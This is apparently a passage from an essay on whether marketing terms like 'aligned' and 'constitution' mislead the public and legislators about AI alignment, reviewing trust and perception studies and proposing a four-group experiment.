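"Constitution" could well mislead a parliament more than "aligned" does. Legislators know a constitution as binding law that courts enforce, whereas Anthropic wrote Claude's and can rewrite it. The Parliament has since widened its choice of models, and The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI to stop MEPs pasting* reports that a new internal platform offers models from several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

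### What do people take "alignment" to mean?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of the public this question. The closest study, *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), asked five computer science students to rank four answers to a contentious request according to what "an aligned assistant" should produce. One request was for bullet points praising arranged marriage, for a talk at a mosque. The students thought aloud as they ranked and then described an ideal answer. This would be a good way to find out what ordinary customers expect, but the researchers chose students who were likely to have views on AI alignment already, and five people are too few to generalize from.

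Even specialists often don't know the term well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom about two-thirds were academics and 9% worked in AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, while 47% knew it well or fairly well. More experts have probably come across it since. But if so many specialists knew so little about it, most customers are unlikely to have had a technical meaning in mind for marketing to distort, and an advertisement might supply the first meaning they learn.

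People may also expect AI to agree with them before any company tells them it will. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with money at stake. Participants made economic choices about matters such as risk, waiting for a reward and sharing with others, then predicted what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also tended to expect the AI to choose as they did, so a cautious person would typically expect a cautious AI.

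"Alignment" in this experiment means similarity between human and AI choices, which is narrower than user alignment. The researchers found the overestimate without showing anyone an advertisement, so "aligned with you" may confirm a belief that customers already hold. If a survey found that customers overestimate alignment, researchers couldn't attribute this to marketing without a comparison group who hadn't seen any.

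### Do labels change trust?

The closest evidence comes from experiments on humanlike descriptions of AI, and their results are mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products. Each time, one product in the pair, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a plain one. Participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better output.

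When the question was about personal trust, people picked the product with the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%), which is consistent with chance. The exception most relevant to ChatGPT is the pair of personal assistants, where people picked the humanlike description in 348 of 624 choices (56%). When asked which assistant would give better output, they picked it only 51% of the time. People seem to have been slightly more willing to trust a humanlike assistant without expecting better answers from it.

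Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues always had to choose one of two products, and several commented that they distrusted both. The study would not have detected a description that made people trust AI products in general a little more, a limit that matters for marketing. "Aligned" also isn't clearly a humanlike word in the way that "decides" or "tells" is.

Descriptions can have larger effects on what people think an AI system is. Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second study with 604 people found the same, though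 the effects on how much people relied on a model's factual answers were less clear.

Text inside the product can also affect how people see it. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that displayed its "thinking". They found the chatbot warm when this text was emotionally supportive, and trustworthy and competent when the text emphasised expertise. When no thinking was visible, they found the chatbot less warm and less engaging.

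These results show that a short message can change people's idea of a language model, so marketing could plausibly change their idea of alignment. But a video about companions conveys far more than one adjective in a blog post, and none of the experiments used the word "aligned".

### A study that would measure it

No study appears to have tested whether AI marketing changes what people think alignment is. It wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could recruit 3,840 adults, divide them at random into four groups of 960, and show everyone the same web page for an invented assistant, with one line changed:

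| Group | The line that changes | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Designed to be useful" | A baseline |
| 2 | "On your side" | The effect of promising loyalty in ordinary words |
| 3 | "Aligned with you" | The effect of the word itself |
| 4 | "Aligned with you", linked to a definition | Whether published definitions help |

Participants would first explain in their own words what "AI alignment" means. Raters who didn't know which page each participant had seen would sort the answers into types, such as satisfaction, politeness, a finished feature or a research problem. Participants would then judge whether developers can already guarantee that an AI system pursues its intended goals when nobody is checking. Developers can't, so a "yes" would be a false belief. The researchers would ask again two weeks later, because an impression that fades quickly does little harm.

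If 30% of the first group and 36% of the third held the false belief, groups of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the second and third groups would be more informative. If "aligned" misled more people than "on your side" did, LaCroix and colleagues would have the evidence about audiences that their argument needs. If both phrases misled people equally, the promise of loyalty would be the cause, and a plainer word wouldn't help. If neither phrase misled people, it would be hard to argue that companies could have foreseen the misunderstanding. The fourth group would show how many people open the definition and whether it corrects their mistakes.

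An experiment like this would overstate the effect on the public, because it shows the word to everyone in the third and fourth groups, while most customers never see it. If one ChatGPT user in 50 reads such a claim, a rise of six percentage points among readers would be only 0.12 points among all users. The researchers should therefore run the experiment separately with journalists and public officials, who are more likely to read company blogs and whose misunderstandings can end up in a newspaper or in official documents like those of the Parliament's archives unit.
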